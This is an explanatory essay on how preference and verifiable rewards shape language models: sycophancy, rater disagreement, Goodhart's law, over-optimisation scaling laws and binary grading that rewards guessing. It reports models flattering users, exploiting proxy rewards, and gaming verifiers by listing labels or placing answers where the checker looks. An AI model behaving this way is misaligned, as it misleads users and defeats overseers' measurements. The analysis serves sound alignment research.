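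The thumbs data are a plausible cause, but OpenAI has not isolated their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have played a part. Memory can affect sycophancy without any training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

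### Approval and benefit

People might reasonably like agreeable answers if those answers did them good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do when people ask for personal advice. They first found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

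The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who received endorsing replies felt 43 to 62 per cent more in the right in the imagined conflicts and 25 per cent more in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 21 to 28 per cent lower in the imagined conflicts and 10 per cent lower in the real ones. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI protected them from these effects.

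Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the model again, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Many described the sycophantic models as objective or fair.

This is good evidence that people can approve of replies that don't benefit them, though it has limits. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters compare replies side by side. The experiments measured what people intended, not whether they later made up with the other person. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study also had no truly neutral reply for comparison.

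In feedback from Claude users, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise finds above-average rates of thumbs-up for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by undermining their judgement. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such replies. The paper acknowledges that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case the thumbs-up would reflect a settled wish rather than a mistake.

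A metric can therefore predict approval accurately and still be the wrong metric. Suppose people choose the answer that serves the user better in 90 of 100 pairs, and the flattering answer in the other ten. A metric that predicts approval perfectly will match all 100 choices, while one that always picks the more beneficial answer will match only 90. A developer who judges metrics by how well they predict choices will keep the approval metric, even after collecting more choices. The policy can then raise its score by writing more answers like the ten flattering ones.

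### When raters disagree

Raters differ from one another, as well as from the developer or the user's interests. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A would win a head-to-head vote against either B or C. The majority preferences form no cycle, so a single score for each answer can reproduce their order.

Now fit a Bradley–Terry model, with every pair compared equally often. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which for A means

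σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for A if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number that the raters give it. The same condition holds for B, which has 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 wins, and for C, which has 0.4. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so B must have the highest score. Setting C's score to zero, the solution is about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A:

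| Comparison | Raters who agree | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 60% | 42% |
| A better than C | 60% | 78% |
| B better than C | 100% | 82% |

With β = 0.1, a policy trained to the optimum on these scores would multiply its odds of producing B rather than A by about 21, even though most raters prefer A.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count when raters' choices depend on something the preference model isn't given, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. This matches an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs equally likely to appear.

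Putting B first is a sensible compromise, because every rater ranks B first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. But the result also depends heavily on which comparisons the developer chooses, and that is harder to defend. A would score higher than B if C were left out. A would also score higher if C stayed but raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Neither change requires any rater to change their opinion, and developers often choose pairs for convenience.

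Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the result also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's wins would drop to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. A hired labeller has little reason to do this, but an organised group voting on a public site might have one.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain twenty units. Mentioning it produces an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving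 it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Numerical ratings could in principle recover strength of feeling, because their average reflects it. But people use rating scales inconsistently, which was one reason for collecting comparisons. Counting strength of feeling also gives more influence to people with extreme views, which may be good or bad. If disagreement is only noise that affects every answer in the same way, none of this matters much, because the fitted scores then rank the answers in the same order as the averages.

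Disagreement can come from the instructions as well as the raters. For HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one preference model on each half of the data and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 per cent of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent and the combined model in 25.1 per cent. The harmlessness model could not replace the others, because it predicted which answer people found more helpful only 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

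### Reading what the data reward

A developer can look for such biases before training. Sharma and colleagues' regression detects them in the human choices. *SEAL* (2024) instead examines the finished preference model, using a measure called feature imprint. This measure comes from a regression that predicts the model's scores from labels for whether each feature is present, and each coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds to the score. For a preference model from the OpenAssistant project, tested on Anthropic's comparisons, harmlessness had a coefficient of 2.09. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 2.09 points predicts that 89 per cent of people would choose the harmless answer, other things being equal. Helpfulness, eloquence, sentiment and privacy protection also had strong effects.

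Using both methods can show where a bias entered. If the preference model favours long answers but the raters do not, the bias came from fitting the model. If both do, it came from the raters' choices. Both methods can find only the features that someone thought to label, and an effect attributed to one feature may come from something unlabelled that tends to accompany it. A coefficient is relevant to training only to the extent that it reflects differences between answers to the same prompt, which Sharma and colleagues ensured by comparing the two answers in each pair.

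*SEAL* also reports that the preference model disagreed with the human choice in more than a quarter of cases, and treats this as a systematic failure. Some of it may be, but labellers on the summarisation and InstructGPT projects disagreed with each other about as often, so the rate alone does not show that a preference model has learned badly.

### Changing what the comparisons record

Better instructions and closer contact with labellers are the most direct remedy, and Stiennon and colleagues' training programme largely closed the gap that Ziegler and colleagues had found. Ziegler and colleagues also suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing the best summary. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worse may still agree that both flaws exist, which makes careless work easier to detect.

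Instructions cannot settle disagreements between groups of people. A developer can train a separate preference model for each group or each instruction and then combine the scores with explicit weights, if the data record who made each choice and under which instruction. Someone still has to choose the weights, but others can inspect them. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and announced plans to give users more control.

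Where the data do not record the source of a disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some raters love and others reject gets a large spread. On HH-RLHF, the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained fell from 0.89 for the helpful data and 0.77 for the harmless data to 0.53 when the two were combined, so the method detected the conflict without being told about it. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution. With another version of the method, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from the standard model's 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent,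 while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Such pessimistic scoring gives something like a veto to whichever group objects. That suits dangerous requests, but it could make answers on contested subjects very bland.

For a simple bias such as length, a developer can add a term to the fitted model:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ ln[length of A/length of B])

The length term accounts for the part of people's choices that length predicts, and the developer leaves it out when using r as the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar adjustment to estimate how much of their policies' success was due to length. The correction can go too far, because longer summaries sometimes win by including more of what matters, and r may then leave out some of the credit for that content.

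Agreement is harder to correct in this way, since a penalty on all agreement would punish answers that rightly support the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting more representative raters, then checking and reweighting the data according to whether the user's claim was valid. Sharma and colleagues tried a method that needs less work. They began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, then scored the result with the same preference model. Best-of-n selection then produced fewer sycophantic answers than it did with the unmodified preference model, but still many more than with an ideal metric that always preferred the truth.

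None of these methods measures whether an answer served the user. According to The Decoder, Cheng and colleagues want developers to optimise for long-term effects as well as immediate satisfaction. For advice about a quarrel, that might mean asking weeks later whether the two people had made up. This feedback would be slow to collect, many users would not reply, and other events would affect the outcome. It would also apply to a whole conversation, whereas a comparison produces a judgement of a single answer within minutes.

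## What happens when a metric is optimised too far

A preference model can have its raters' biases from the start. Even if it scored ordinary answers well, it can also make the policy worse later in training. Training finds the highest-scoring answers, and some of those score high only because the preference model is wrong about them. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the score still rises but quality falls, as happened with one of Stiennon and colleagues' early preference models.

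Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on new prompts, because it has learned how to raise the score, but the score no longer tracks quality.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, comes from a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause the collapse and often occur together.

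Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. If tired raters chose at random on some pairs, a summary's score depends partly on luck, and picking the highest-scoring summary selects for luck as well as quality.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the metric was accurate. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer was better in every pair that people compared, the preference model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy keeps adding text after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. The relationship between a feature and quality can also change abruptly. Each added detail may improve a summary of the beach post until the summary exceeds the task's 48-token limit.

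Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a preference model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then earn that reward by padding its answers without making them more informative. Comparisons of very long answers would correct the extremal error, but correcting the causal error requires raters to compare pairs in which the longer answer is not more informative, such as a padded answer and a short, informative one.

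Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the metric. For example, if a developer uses a quality score to select web pages for training, advertisers who learn how the score works can write advertisements that pass. A sufficiently capable policy could also manipulate its own metric. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

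### When the error is only noise

Suppose that a summary's score S is its quality Q plus an independent error Z, and that Q and Z both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Take a summary with a score of 2. Q and Z play identical roles in the sum, so their expected values given the total must be equal. They add up to 2, so each is 1, and half of any gain in score is real. For unequal variances, the general formula is

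E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q)/[Var(Q) + Var(Z)]

If the noise has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

The best of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing among sixteen summaries with a perfect metric would improve quality by that much on average. If the metric has noise with the same standard deviation as quality, its scores are √2 times as spread out as quality. The winner's score is then on average 2.50 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and its quality is on average 1.25 above.

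With this kind of noise, optimisation improves quality less than the score suggests. The fraction in the formula is always positive, though, so a higher score still means higher expected quality, however far the selection goes. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall as the score rose, and they conclude that either their noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

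*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". That means replacing each score with the expected quality given that score. This corrects the estimates of quality, but it changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer that scores 3 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.0, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice.

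The argument also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimisation depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

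According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors in the reward. If one in a million of the original model's answers gets 1,000 points it does not deserve, a policy that writes such answers 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points of average reward without improving its other answers, and it moves only about 0.08 nats from the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while their quality stays at the original model's level. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty does raise quality. The preference models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

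### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy against a proxy reward model before quality declined. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10 per cent of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO.

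Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in average gold score. These formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and their values differ by method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that improvement.

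To find the peaks, set the derivative of R with respect to d to zero. For best-of-n this gives α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α/2β

For reinforcement learning it gives α − β ln d − β = 0, so

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Suppose best-of-n selection has α = 1.2 and β = 0.3 (invented values). The gain peaks at d = 2 (4 nats), where it is 2 × (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.2. Reaching 4 nats takes about 147 draws per prompt. At d = 4 (16 nats), which takes about 24 million draws per prompt, the formula gives a gain of zero, so the selected answers would be no better than a single random draw.

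Dividing each formula by its value at the peak removes α and β. If x is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance, the remaining share of the peak gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning:

| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak distance | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
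| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a developer need not find the exact peak. The distances are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence to produce the same effect. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

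The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies held up better under optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in β matter because the position of the peak depends on it exponentially. With α at 0.6, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and double the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they read its decline as a sign that larger preference models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

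Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

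Developers add the KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a run used the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that starting point, but did not steer it towards better answers at a given distance. It therefore had the same effect on quality as early stopping, which means ending a run before the proxy score has finished rising.

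The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers therefore set it to zero in their other experiments. They caution that the finding could be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each step. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

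If Gao and colleagues are right, a developer who uses the penalty does not have to choose when to stop training, but must still choose how far the model may move from its starting point. Either choice requires some trusted measure of quality, because the proxy score does not show when quality has peaked.

### How far the comparisons can take a policy

The right distance should depend on how much the preference model has learned, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach the question from theory. They assume that the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in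 quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The budget limits the gain because the best of n random responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and selecting it moves the policy by roughly ln n nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most about σ√(2K). The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the most a policy can do is find the best of these.

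Suppose every comparison is relevant, so p = 1, and the budget is large enough not to matter. With 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 9.90 and the bound is 4.45σ. With 100,000, the logarithm is 12.21 and the bound is 4.94σ, so ten times as much data raises the bound by 11 per cent. The simpler rule that the gain grows as √(ln M) gives a ratio of √(5/4), an increase of 12 per cent. More data helps more when little of it is relevant. If p is 0.001, the same tenfold increase raises the bound by 32 per cent.

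Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K close to ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With p = 1, that is 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000. A smaller budget underuses the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. These figures suit an efficient method such as best-of-n, but 9.2 nats would probably be too early to stop a reinforcement-learning run.

The bound levels off as K grows, whereas the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured eventually fell. They differ because the proof uses an ideal proxy that scores every response at its expected quality given the comparisons, as the Bayesian correction would, so a response about which nothing is known gets an average score. With such a proxy, a policy's expected quality always equals its expected score, so further optimisation can be useless but not harmful. A trained network extrapolates to responses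 that nobody compared, and optimising the policy against it favours those it scores too highly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached by best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this score, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve in ln M, 80.3 per cent for one in √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. The √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better than the ln M curve for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

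This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but it does not confirm the figure of 12 per cent, because each curve included a constant that the researchers were free to fit. They left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Over-optimisation without a preference model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. Their gold score was the share of model summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

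Quality first improved and then declined as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With loose KL budgets, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so verbosity was not the only cause. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the fit is weak evidence for the exact formula.

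The DPO loss does not constrain how often a policy writes an answer that nobody compared with another. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy writes A and B equally often. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything. The loss then depends only on the odds between A and B, and it is lowest when those odds are even. A policy that writes A and B half the time each minimises the loss, but so does one that writes C 98 per cent of the time and A and B 1 per cent each.

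In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods made the compared sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. With DPO, any probability that the compared sequences lose goes to unseen ones.

### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and constraints

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which is how Christiano and colleagues avoided the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new preference model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

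k × (d/k)[α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This exceeds the gain from a single round by βd ln k. Each further round adds less, since ln k rises by 0.69 from the first round to the second but by only 0.29 from the third to the fourth.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a simulated rater, collecting new preferences on 1,000 instructions each round. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new preference model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, although it takes more compute each round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round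 often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

A developer who can't collect new comparisons can train several preference models on the existing ones and treat disagreement between the models as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. Suppose four models score one answer 1, 1, 1 and 9, and all four score another answer 2. The mean ranks the first answer higher, 3 to 2, because of one model's error. The lowest score ranks the second answer higher, 2 to 1, and so does the penalised mean, 2 to 1.8, if the penalty is a tenth of the variance.

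Taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. It fails when all the models share an error, which is likely if they were trained on ratings from the same people. If those raters were too fond of long answers, every model will overrate length, and their scores will not disagree enough to reveal the error. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also need more memory and computation, and looks for a less demanding estimate of uncertainty that developers could add to a single trained preference model.

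Lambert also lists constrained optimisation among the remedies. With a KL penalty, how far the policy moves depends on the scale of the scores, which may change when a developer retrains the preference model. A constraint instead fixes the maximum distance whatever the scale, as in Aouad and colleagues' budget K. A developer could also cap the reward at the level where a trusted measure last improved. Both approaches require someone to choose the limit.

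### A model as the gold standard

Most of these measurements use a model in place of people, so they miss part of the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. A proxy that perfectly copied a sycophantic gold model would therefore show no over-optimisation. They also warn that preference models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistakes, the gold score will keep rising on answers that people would reject.

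One of their examples shows that a gold model can misjudge a single answer. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 draws, the proxy selected an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored −0.34, a clear case of over-optimisation. With 30,000 draws, the proxy selected a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves are clean only when averaged over many questions.

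A gold model can also be unreliable on outputs unlike those it was tested on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right for 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They used it as the gold standard for rating story-writing policies trained with smaller judges. One policy's gold rating, on a chess-style scale, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The stories may have become much worse, but the 79 per cent accuracy was measured on stories written by people, and the researchers stress that it does not establish how reliable the gold judge is on stories from an optimised policy. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

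Developers without a larger model to serve as the gold standard can split their data. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained a separate preference model on each half of a set of comparisons. They used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. This test can reveal errors specific to one preference model, but a bias in the raters' choices will normally be present in both halves.

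## Grading against a known answer

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so the developer needs neither a reference text to imitate nor a preference model. If the stored answer to an algebra problem is 17, a solution that ends in 17 gets a verifiable reward of 1, and any other solution gets 0. Over-optimisation against a preference model comes largely from the model's errors on unfamiliar answers, and an exact check does not make those errors.

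### What a check covers

In mathematics, the prompt usually asks the model to write its final answer in a fixed place. A program extracts that answer and compares it with the stored one. Comparing the characters alone would reject 3/2 when the stored answer is 1.5, so developers add rules for equivalent forms or ask a language model to decide. For programming tasks, the grader runs the model's code. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a first-hand account of work on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the model writes a Python program, the test results become the reward, and a variant of GRPO reinforces the tokens that earn large rewards.

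The institute's earlier Tülu 3 project gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in late 2024, and DeepSeek R1 followed early in 2025. The method spread because running a test costs far less than paying a labeller, and because mathematics and programming have large stocks of solved problems. A reliable check also stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point, so developers can train for longer than with a preference model.

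A check measures exactly the property it tests and nothing else. If the reward depends only on the final number, a derivation with two mistakes that cancel gets the same reward as a sound one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured two unrewarded properties in Qwen2.5 models: how much the written reasoning affects the final answer, and whether a verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. RLVR raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either property. Adding both properties to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy.

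Correct answers can also come from shortcuts. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* studied two problems that each have a single best solution, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Training improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the output labelled each example correctly. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and instead listed each train's label, which passes the check but cannot be used to label new trains.

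The program that extracts the answer is also part of the check. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument* points out that in most open training code, one function extracts the answer, computes the reward and reports the accuracy. A model that only learns to put its answer where the function searches for it will then appear to have improved at mathematics. In a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same run looked like a success, a failure or a reversal depending on how the researcher measured it. The experiment used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence of how often the measurements disagree, though it does show that they can.

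### Guessing and abstaining

The scoring rule also affects whether a model guesses or abstains. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

When a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, no update directly reinforces an abstention. Suppose the policy answers an obscure question eight times, with one correct guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The average score is 0.125, so the correct guess gets an advantage of 0.875 and the abstention gets −0.125, the same as each wrong guess. An abstention can never score above its group's average because 0 is the lowest possible score.

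Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They assume that the model is unsure which answers the grader will accept, but that the grader always accepts at least one answer that is not an abstention. The chances of acceptance for all possible answers therefore sum to at least 1. If the number of possible answers is finite, at least one guess must have a positive expected score, while every abstention scores zero. The proof covers any binary grader and any beliefs the model has about the answer.

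Kalai and colleagues also reviewed influential benchmarks to see how common such grading is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A developer who wants a high score on these benchmarks has an incentive to train a model to guess rather than express uncertainty.

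*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should generate some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Binary grading doesn't explain why these falsehoods arise, but it does explain why later training may fail to replace them with admissions of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* mentions two other possible causes: preference training that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and fine-tuning that sharpens the model's probabilities. The proof shows that binary grading rewards guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing it causes.

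A deduction for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident. The expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence is:

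| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 10% confident | 60% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, the eight answers to the obscure question would average −2.125. The abstention would then have an advantage of 2.125 and each wrong guess −0.875, so the update would make abstaining more likely.

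Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on the use. A person trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess that is 30 per cent likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose may not want one that is 90 per cent likely. Unless the prompt states the penalty, the model can only learn one level of caution for every use. A heavy penalty can also hold back learning on hard problems. If the model solves 20 per cent of them and the penalty is 3, answering has an expected score of −2.2, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to solve them.

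### Rewarding stated confidence

If the model states how confident it is, users can apply their own thresholds. Suppose it gives an answer together with a number q between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

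p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward, at p², by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 10 per cent gives an expected reward of 0.01, while a stated confidence of 90 per cent gives −0.63. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. The squared error alone would not provide that incentive, because with q = p its average is p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

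Damani and colleagues study this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), and one of their experiments tests whether the squared error could give way to another scoring rule. The obvious alternative is the logarithmic score, which adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honesty is the best policy under this rule as well, and the expected reward at q = p is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

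This is 0 at p = 0 and −0.30 at p = 1/3, and it stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. On a hard task, a model therefore scores higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, than by making an honest attempt.

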